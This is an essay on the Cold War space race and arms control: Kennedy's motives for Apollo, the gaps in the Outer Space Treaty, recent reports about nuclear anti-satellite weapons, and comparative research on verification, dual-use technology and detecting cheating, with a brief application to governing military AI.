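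Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that other countries would tend to side with whichever power they expected to lead the world, and increasingly judged this by achievements in space. The pressure to act came more from Johnson than from NASA. At a meeting with senators on 3 May, NASA's head, James Webb, doubted whether this was the time to ask for $33 billion over ten years. Johnson replied that he would wait a month if necessary "for people to get guts enough to make solid recommendations".

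On 8 May Webb and Defense Secretary McNamara sent Johnson a report that divided space projects into four types: scientific, commercial, military and prestige. They thought the United States was behind only in prestige projects. They recommended a Moon landing as part of the Cold War contest, and said that such successes brought prestige even when their other value was "marginal or economically unjustified".

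Kennedy put the proposal to Congress on 25 May, when the United States had fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. In the speech, quoted in DPLA's *International Politics*, he said that no other space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind". NASA had been aiming for a landing in 1967, partly because American officials expected a spectacular Soviet space mission for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. It asked Kennedy to promise a landing by the end of the decade instead, which gave its engineers two more years, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*.

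### What Kennedy told Webb in private

In a meeting that Kennedy secretly recorded on 21 November 1962, he and Webb discussed whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more to bring the landing forward by several months. Kennedy asked whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several. Webb wanted the United States to lead in every area of space, and he feared that scientists would withdraw their support if everything else had to give way to Apollo.

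Kennedy disagreed. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, he told Webb that everything NASA did should help it reach the Moon before the Russians, because the Soviet Union had "made this a test of the system". Otherwise, he said, the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space". He compared the programme's billions with the $7 million the government was spending on desalination. When Webb said that bigger rockets and better science would also show American leadership, Kennedy brought up a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that supposedly made the United States the best in the world. "That's wonderful," he said, "but nobody knows anything about it!"

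This is unusually good evidence of motive, because Kennedy was speaking privately and his words match the memo he wrote nineteen months earlier. But he was trying to win an argument with an official and may have exaggerated his indifference. He also mentioned "defense implications" without saying what they were. Webb later set out his case for leading in all areas of space in a letter that NASA has published, and Kennedy did not ask Congress for the extra money.

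### The budget and the polls

NASA's share of federal spending rose almost sixfold in the five years after Kennedy's speech. It then fell almost as quickly, starting three years before the landing.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.33 | 0.16% |
| 1960 | 0.52 | 0.43% |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 2.29% |
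| 1964 | 5.10 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 2.31% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 1.92% |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 1.61% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 1.48% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 1.35% |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 1.21% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 0.98% |

Public enthusiasm did not drive the increase. The surveys collected in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) show that throughout the 1960s between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. The only poll in which a majority (53 per cent) thought Apollo was worth its cost came in July 1969, the month of the landing. In 1964 only 26 per cent told Gallup that the country should "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon.

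For most of the decade voters tolerated Apollo without demanding it, which left politicians free to start it and later to cut it. The polls do not show that Americans hated the programme. People often like a programme but dislike its price, and Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. In October 1965, more than half of respondents favoured paying for trips to the Moon.

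### The offer to go together

Kennedy twice suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after his speech to Congress. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", and then said disarmament would have to come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

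By September 1963 Kennedy had more reasons to seek cooperation again. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed the test ban, Apollo's costs were rising, and an election was a year away. On 18 September he told Webb he was not sure the space programme had "much political positives", in a recording that the National Coalition for History describes. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him the same day to choose between racing and cooperating. If the countries cooperated, Bundy wrote, "the pressure comes off", and the government could claim that its crash programme had persuaded the Soviet Union to cooperate. Two days later Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition".

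The Soviet government did not reply officially. Some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society. He also had a military reason for caution. Soviet space rockets came from the missile programme, so American engineers working with Soviet engineers would have learned about both.

At home, supporters of Apollo treated the offer as a threat to its funding. According to Aviation Week's *Kennedy's Offer Stirs Confusion, Dismay*, the editor of the aerospace industry's main magazine called it an "extraordinary feat of political contortion". *The Partnership*, Apollo Explorer's copy of NASA's official history of US-Soviet cooperation, reports that in December Congress banned NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent, and repeated the ban in later years. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight, said he trembled at the thought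 of fitting American and Soviet equipment together.

Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 removed the main sponsor of the joint lunar mission offer. President Johnson renewed it at the UN in December, but discussion soon died out. *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reported a claim that year by Khrushchev's son Sergei that his father had decided in November 1963 to accept. A son's recollection after 34 years is weak evidence, and Congress could still have refused to fund the mission. The offer never got beyond discussion by officials, the first step of traction, although the two governments agreed during the same decade to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

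### Missiles, contractors and engineers

Missile technology explains the alarm over Sputnik better than it explains Apollo. By 1961 Webb and McNamara considered the United States ahead of the Soviet Union in military uses of space. The upper stages of Apollo's Saturn V rocket burned liquid hydrogen, which must be kept at about −423 °F and so is a poor fuel for a missile that has to be ready at short notice. In September 1963 Kennedy told Webb that the programme would face trouble unless they could give it "some military justification and not just prestige". Webb argued that all of it could be directly or indirectly useful to the military, but warned that McNamara would not want to support it on those grounds, according to The Space Review. Kennedy was still looking for a military justification two years into the programme, so he probably had not started it for one.

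Contractors and congressional districts gained a great deal from Apollo. At the peak, NASA's contractors employed some 375,000 people on its programmes. One of the three private citizens Johnson consulted in April 1961 was George Brown, whose Houston construction firm had long backed him. That September, NASA chose Houston for its new centre for crewed flight. But most of the lobbying on record came after the decision to go to the Moon. Webb told Kennedy in 1962 that the aircraft maker McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on its spacecraft but he had allowed $16 million, and that Boeing was offering 7,000 workers for a job that needed about 4,000. Companies with idle engineers wanted the programme to go faster, but they could not stop the budget from falling after 1966, though they still had plenty to lose.

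NASA's engineers had studied a lunar landing for about two years before Kennedy proposed one in May 1961, and Logsdon rejects the idea that officials invented the plan in a weekend. But Eisenhower had turned down a landing in December 1960, and Kennedy had declined to speed up the lunar programme in March 1961. The engineers' plans changed little between March and May, but Gagarin's flight in April changed what Kennedy wanted. The engineers therefore had little influence on his decision to act, though they strongly influenced his choice of a Moon landing because their comparison of rockets favoured it.

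Prestige is the explanation for Apollo that best fits the historical record. Kennedy looked for the most visible goal he could win, and he admitted in private that he cared more about being first than about science. But the people who planned Apollo saw prestige and security as connected. Johnson expected a victory in space to win allies, so he saw it as a way to gain power without building weapons.

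### After the landing

NASA's budget fell before 1969 partly because the agency had finished most of its launch sites and rockets, and partly because the Vietnam War and anti-poverty programmes competed for money. But Congress and the president were also already unwilling to pay for a successor to Apollo. For the 1967 fiscal year, NASA wanted about $450 million to reuse Apollo's equipment for longer scientific missions, but it received $80 million.

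Reaching the Moon first removed the strongest argument for spending more. In 1969 Gallup found that 53 per cent of Americans opposed an attempt to land on Mars and 39 per cent favoured it. President Nixon rejected NASA's plans for a Mars expedition and a lunar base. The agency cancelled three planned lunar landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. Adjusted for inflation, NASA's budget in 1975 was about a third of its 1964 peak.

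NASA survived, along with the firms and districts that depended on it. NASA's share of federal spending has mostly stayed between 0.3 and 1 per cent since then, and in January 2026 Congress rejected nearly all of a 24 per cent cut the White House had proposed. Domestic interests seem to explain this smaller, steadier programme better than they explain Apollo.

A priority that depends on beating a rival can also persist without good evidence that the rival is competing. When Kennedy told Webb in November 1962 that they were in a race, the United States had no solid evidence of a Soviet programme to land people on the Moon. According to NASA, the Soviet leadership committed to one only in 1964, three years after the United States. Kennedy still had reason to worry about prestige, since the Soviet Union had achieved most of the famous firsts in space.

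The race to the Moon also made cooperation harder. Apollo's supporters in Congress had justified its cost by the need to win, so a shared landing would have weakened their case for funding it. Smaller projects did not have this problem. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange weather data from satellites. In July 1975, when neither government was still trying to reach the Moon first, an American crew in a leftover Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit.

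## The Outer Space Treaty: what was banned and what was left out

In January 1967, while still racing each other to the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit and forbids any country to claim territory in space. It left both countries' armed forces free to continue nearly everything they were already doing there. The treaty now has 118 parties, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, and its admirers cite it as proof that governments can agree to limit a dangerous use of a technology before anyone has tried it.

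### From a resolution to a treaty

In August 1961, after a second Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, Khrushchev boasted that his country could replace its cosmonauts with other cargo and land it anywhere in the world. Americans took this as a threat to put bombs in orbit. In September 1962 the US deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put bombs in orbit.

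The Cuban missile crisis followed a month later and renewed the United Nations' interest in a ban, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty*. In September 1963 Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree to a ban. Kennedy supported the idea the next day, in the speech in which he proposed a joint flight to the Moon. On 17 October the Assembly passed Resolution 1884, which called on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. The resolution was not legally binding, so Kennedy did not have to take it to the Senate, which had just finished debating the test ban. In December another resolution declared that no country could claim the Moon or any other part of space.

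The Moon race made a binding treaty more urgent. In February 1966 a Soviet probe, Luna 9, made the first soft landing on the Moon. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and the American and Soviet governments submitted drafts in June. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States soon accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of outer space. The Soviet Union in turn gave up a demand that any country hosting one power's tracking station offer the same facilities to the other.

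The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1966, and diplomats signed it on 27 January 1967. The US Senate consented unanimously in April, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the treaty took effect on 10 October.

### Article IV, word by word

Article IV contains the weapons ban. In the text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the parties promise "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space "in any other manner", such as in orbit around the Sun.

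"Place" refers to deployment, so a country may build a nuclear-armed satellite and keep it in a warehouse. "In orbit" leaves out ballistic missiles, whose warheads leave the atmosphere but fall back without circling the Earth. The Cyprus Mail commentary *Russia nuclear space plan would breach international law* (2026) calls this exemption "absurd but true", though neither superpower would have signed without it. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but the term is usually taken to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

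The second paragraph of Article IV is much stricter, but it applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. Countries must use these "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and may not build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres there. Military personnel may still go there for research, and many Apollo astronauts were serving officers.

| | In Earth orbit | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Banned | Banned |
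| Conventional weapons | Allowed | Banned |
| Military bases | Allowed | Banned |
| Military personnel doing research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Territorial claims | Banned | Banned |

The superpowers never treated the treaty as a ban on all weapons in space, although the Arms Control Association notes that some analysts argue its repeated references to peaceful purposes amount to one. In the 1970s the Soviet Union put a cannon on a military space station, Salyut 3, and test-fired it by remote control. From 1968 it also tested satellites that could approach another satellite and blow up beside it. The United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific from 1964 to 1975, which Article IV allowed because the missiles were based on the ground.

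### Why the bans cost so little

Bombs in orbit would have been a poor substitute for missiles. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so it might pass close enough to attack a particular city only twice a day. A missile can hit that city at half an hour's notice. To match this, a country would need a satellite to pass every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, which would take at least 24 satellites. These could threaten other cities too, but each would need a large rocket to launch it, and nobody could repair its warhead in orbit.

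An orbital bomb would also be less accurate, because it would have to brake at exactly the right moment to hit its target. It would travel at nearly 8 kilometres a second, so braking one second late would move the point of impact by more than 7 kilometres. Commanders could contact it only when it passed over a ground station or a ship, and an enemy might jam the signal. Gilpatric said in 1962 that putting such weapons in orbit would not be a rational strategy for either country in the foreseeable future.

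There were even fewer reasons to build military bases on the Moon. In 1959 the US Army proposed a base that would house twelve soldiers by the end of 1966, but the Eisenhower administration did not pursue the plan.

Giving up territory was easy because in 1966 neither government could be sure of reaching the Moon first. Each could see the ban as insurance against the other winning the race and claiming the best sites, or the whole Moon. The winner would still get the prestige that was the main purpose of the Moon programme. After American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon in 1969, Congress passed a law stating that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty.

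### Protecting the spy satellites

Both governments relied on photographs from space by the time they negotiated the treaty. The Soviet Union had obtained its first in 1962. That year, Soviet diplomats proposed that the United Nations prohibit using satellites to gather intelligence over other countries. They dropped this demand in the autumn of 1963, once Soviet spy satellites were working regularly.

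Article IV protects spy satellites because it requires peaceful use of the Moon but not of orbits. If the requirement had covered orbits as well, each government could have called the other's spy satellites illegal. American officials were ready to argue that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive rather than non-military, but the final wording made it unnecessary to settle the point.

Secrecy about spy satellites also made inspection unattractive. Examining every satellite before launch would have been the surest way to check for bombs, but it would also have shown inspectors the cameras. This was another transparency-security trade-off, and because orbital bombs were of so little use, both governments could choose secrecy without much risk. In March 1967, two months after the signing, Johnson told a private audience that photographs from space were worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme,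 because they had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were badly wrong.

### A weapon that stopped short of a full orbit

On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system". Its rocket would put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit. The warhead could fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from the south, whereas most American warning radars faced north.

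McNamara said the weapon did not break the treaty, because it would not complete an orbit and the tests had not involved nuclear warheads. He could have taken a stricter view, since an object at orbital height and speed is arguably in orbit even if it doesn't go all the way round. But that would have meant accusing Moscow of violating a new treaty over a weapon he considered less accurate than an ordinary missile.

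The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these launchers from 1969. The two governments agreed to ban the system in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never took effect, and the Soviet Union retired the last launchers in 1983. By then American satellites could detect a missile launch in any direction, so the southern route had lost most of its value.

McNamara could not check what a Soviet satellite carried. The treaty lets parties visit each other's stations on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return, but it has no similar provision for satellites. The treaty has "no measures for compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty*. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations, and any party can leave on a year's notice. *Detecting Atomic Weapons in Space* (Gough, 2026) reports on new research proposing a way to detect a nuclear weapon in orbit,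 but no government has agreed to make such a check part of the treaty.

### The Moon Agreement

The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon but does not settle whether a company may keep what it digs up there. In 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted another treaty, the Moon Agreement, to address this question. It declared the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". When mining was about to become feasible, its parties would set up an international system to manage it and would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries.

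American diplomats helped negotiate the agreement, but it met opposition at home. The L5 Society, a small group that wanted people to settle in space, hired a Washington lobbyist and argued that companies would never invest in mining if they had to share the proceeds. Leading senators also objected, and the United States did not sign. The Soviet Union and China also stayed out, while France and India signed but never ratified. The agreement took effect in 1984 and now has 17 parties, after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell resources they extract in space.

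The Moon Agreement also came before the technology was ready, since nobody was mining the Moon in 1979 and nobody is today. Its failure suggests agreeing early is not enough. The 1967 treaty required the superpowers to give up weapons they considered inferior and territory their rival might have taken first. By 1979 the United States had won the race to the Moon, and the new agreement would have required it to share possible future wealth with countries that could not get there.

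### A new use for a bomb in orbit

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Their resolution also called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, since the treaty allows countries to develop them. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia wanted a ban on all weapons in space, but its resolution calling for one failed in May, with seven votes for and seven against.

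The reported weapon would be used against satellites, unlike the orbital bombs of the 1960s. In July 1962 a US nuclear test called Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Head Topics' *Russia Nuclear Satellite Allegations and Outer Space Treaty Compliance* puts the number of working satellites today at about 15,800. The weapon would not need to be accurate, and it would do the most harm to the countries that depend most on satellites. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told *Welt am Sonntag* in April 2025 that Russia's space capabilities were outdated and that putting nuclear weapons in space would be a way to strengthen them.

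On 23 November 2026, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. The fully built satellite had supposedly been in storage near Moscow for several years. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that some reports say Russia "could" launch it and others that it "apparently plans to", so readers cannot tell how confident the analysts were. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) notes that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had publicly assessed in 2024 that Russia was developing such a satellite. The Kremlin dismissed the German reports (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear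 forces, told Cole, in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

Russia has also told the United Nations that it will no longer provide information on its military satellites, although a 1974 convention requires countries to register their satellites with the UN. The first it left out was Kosmos-2600, launched in February 2026, according to Space.com's *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (2026). The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who noticed the change, said that analysts can still track the satellites and infer that they are military. Registration never revealed whether a satellite carried a bomb, so the main loss is a decades-old habit of openness.

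Countries are openly using the freedom Article IV left them. In September 2026 the US Space Force confirmed for the first time that it has weapons in orbit, though it did not describe them. China warned against turning space into a "battlefield" and Russia said it should be free of all weapons, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms weapons deployed in orbit; China warns against space 'battlefield'* (2026). In December the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that China had tested a weapon in low orbit in late October that destroys its target by collision. Neither the US deployment nor the Chinese test would violate Article IV if the weapons were conventional.

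### Foresight, or a ban on what nobody planned?

Good evidence supports the sceptical reading of the treaty. Gilpatric dismissed orbital bombs more than four years before the signing, when the United States had nothing to gain by feigning a lack of interest. The negotiators did not ban any military use of space that either government valued. When the Soviet Union wanted a weapon close to an orbital bomb, it built one, and the United States did not challenge it.

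But the Soviet Union was clearly interested in such weapons. In 1965 it paraded a large missile through Moscow that a commentator described as orbital. Gilpatric warned that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. The treaty probably helped a little by easing each country's suspicions of the other, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did between neighbours. But nobody can show that either country would have put bombs in orbit without it.

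Recent events support the foresight reading more than the Cold War did. The ban required governments to give up almost nothing in 1967, but it now covers a weapon that Russia may have a reason to want. Without the ban, Russia could argue that putting this weapon in orbit is legal, as the United States does with its own weapons in orbit. Instead, Russia denies planning to do so. The ban therefore has a small effect, but it would not stop a government that had decided to launch.

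The treaty also shows a practical advantage of agreeing early. With no bombs in orbit, neither government had to disarm first, unlike in 1946. In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, credits the treaty to the leadership of Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, and calls AI, like space in their day, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks she exaggerates, since neither space nor AI was ever truly blank, and adds that private interests now drive space exploration. By contrast, the governments that signed in 1967 controlled all their own rockets.

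Chesterman also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control at first, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are clear, it has become hard to control. The negotiators of 1967 could ban orbital bombs because they already understood those weapons. They did not foresee how much armies and economies would come to depend on satellites, and they did not ban anti-satellite weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India have since destroyed satellites of their own in tests. Russia and China proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space in 2008, but the United States rejected it because it offered no way to verify compliance and would have allowed ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

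## When states accept constraints: what comparative studies find

Governments have agreed to limit only a few of the weapons they have built, although arms races are expensive for everyone in them. Political scientists who compare successful and failed negotiations often attribute the failures to problems with verification. Others put more weight on how much governments give up by accepting a limit and on what happens to a government that breaks it.

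### When inspection reveals too much

If two rivals each build 100 tanks, the balance between them stays the same and both are poorer, so they should prefer to build none. They are usually said to build the tanks anyway because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a government can let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating, and they try to explain why governments so often refuse.

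Their explanation is the transparency-security trade-off that troubled both superpowers in 1946. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers to settle their disputes or takes some costly action, such as imposing sanctions, attacking or building up its own arms. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm. Arming costs money and may fail, and the other state may not notice it.

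A deal has to satisfy both states. The monitoring state needs a high enough chance of detecting an attempt to arm that the inspected state would not find it worth trying. That chance has to be higher if the inspected state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. The inspected state needs to know that inspectors will not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

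Suppose a government's rival must inspect at least 12 sites a year to be confident that the government is complying, and the government can safely open up to 15. They can agree on any number from 12 to 15. If the weapons become easier to hide and the rival needs to inspect 20 sites, no number suits both, even though each would still prefer a deal to an arms race.

States can avoid the problem if spies and satellites are good enough to make inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even with a state that could arm quickly and decisively. With perfect monitoring, its rival would detect any arming at once, and so would be no worse prepared than without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

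Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed them because he feared for his life. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn how he was protected. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or this office.

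This is a good explanation of Saddam's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that, without the trade-off, inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That assumes the United States would have left him in power once it was sure he had no weapons, although removing him had been official American policy since 1998.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships and other large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it. The same governments failed to agree on armies or aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 because some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". If France learned of the shortages, it might stop believing Britain's promise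 to defend it against Germany.

Even at sea, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size and that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Coe and Vaynman reply that governments considered small excesses in tonnage marginal.

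The best test of the model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". They later realised they could not accept this themselves, because it would let Soviet inspectors into their most secret factories. In the second round they proposed watching a single factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had decided that their generals' objections to inspection did more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

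Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race, also came to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection plan was not the only change. But the negotiators were still arguing about inspections after they had agreed which missiles to ban, which suggests that verification was a real obstacle and not an excuse.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much harder to limit than others. In their 2023 study *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. This depends on how the equipment looks, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. A warship looks different from a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

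The other feature is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a drone factory might see parts and production methods used in many other weapons and products, whereas those at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Because some of these technologies changed over time, they studied 29 episodes. The table shows how many episodes produced at least one agreement.

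| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 of 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology |
| High integration | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft | 1 of 5, including cyber weapons and recent drones |

They call the combination of high integration and uses that are hard to tell apart the "dead zone". Space technology has been in it since about 1970. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections thorough enough to help would disclose too much.

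Long-range rockets became easier to limit. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and military shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the 1972 missile limits possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The explanations are compatible, since analysts needed both a visible difference and satellites that could photograph it.

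Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. The counts support the role of telling military from civilian use much better than the role of integration. All 18 episodes in which outsiders could tell the two uses apart produced an agreement, compared with 4 of the other 11. High integration alone did not prevent agreement, since 17 of the 21 highly integrated cases produced one. Integration seems to matter more for how agreements are designed, because governments limiting highly integrated technologies usually relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go.

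One weakness of the classification is that Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it, although they give chemical weapons and biological weapons since 1953 the same scores. They rate both as hard to tell from civilian products, with few military uses but many civilian ones. If chemical weapons belonged in the dead zone too, it would contain a treaty with intrusive inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The definition of an agreement is also broad, including treaties that Germany and other defeated countries had to accept, and limits that apply only in certain places, such as those in the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt.

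AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will fall into the dead zone. A military system may look just like a civilian one from outside, and a government that let rivals examine its code might reveal the workings of many of its other systems. They conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This argument is stronger for limits on what AI systems do than for limits on training the largest models, which takes big data centres and large numbers of specialised chips.

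For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest rules on behaviour instead of limits on what states may own. Other governments can often detect an attack even when they could not detect the weapon beforehand, though by then the damage is done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly predicts that negotiators will concentrate on weapons that states can monitor well enough and on behaviour that could escalate a crisis.

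### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Game theorists use a repeated game to show why the speed of detection matters. In each period, two governments choose whether to keep a limit or break it. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it, while a government that breaks it alone gets 5. In a single period, a government always does better by breaking the limit, but one that expects to meet its rival again also has to consider what it will lose later.

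The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government values future payoffs. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.8 today. The factor is lower for leaders who are impatient, expect to lose office or think the agreement will soon collapse.

Suppose each government complies until it discovers cheating and then stops complying for good. If the cheating goes unseen for k periods, the cheater gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards. The two totals are:

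Restraint: 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Cheating: (5 × (1 − δᵏ) + 1 × δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which simplifies to:

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Periods before detection | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15, while cheating is worth 9 if the rival notices after one period and about 16.8 if it notices after four. Slower detection could therefore lead the same two governments to break an agreement they would otherwise keep, even if they became no more hostile and no less patient.

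This calculation assumes that the cheater's payoff drops to 1 after detection. A cheater that has already gained a lasting lead may do much better, because its rival's response hurts it less. If it still gets 2 in every later period, δᵏ must be at least 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If it gets 3 or more, cheating is the better choice however patient the government is, because no δ below 1 is high enough to deter it. The rival can foresee this, so it has no reason to sign.

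Monitors therefore have to catch the cheater before it gains the lead. Negotiators can make this easier by choosing a limit that leaves each side some protection. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country allowed 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much less.

The example leaves out false alarms, which can lead a government to punish a rival that has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because complying no longer protects a government from punishment.

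### What high compliance shows

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment matters little. In their view, when countries break treaties, it is mostly because the wording is unclear, they lack the money or staff to comply, or circumstances change, so advice and assistance work better than sanctions.

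Downs and colleagues object that governments choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may show only that most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty demands its "depth".

In one model, deeper agreements need stronger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The example has two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut, but even threatening never to cooperate again cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

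Many arms treaties were shallow. SALT II would have let the superpowers' stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF Treaty and the treaties of the early 1990s were deeper but made little provision for punishing violations, which seems to contradict Downs and colleagues. They answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to disprove. They also admit that their measure of depth is crude.

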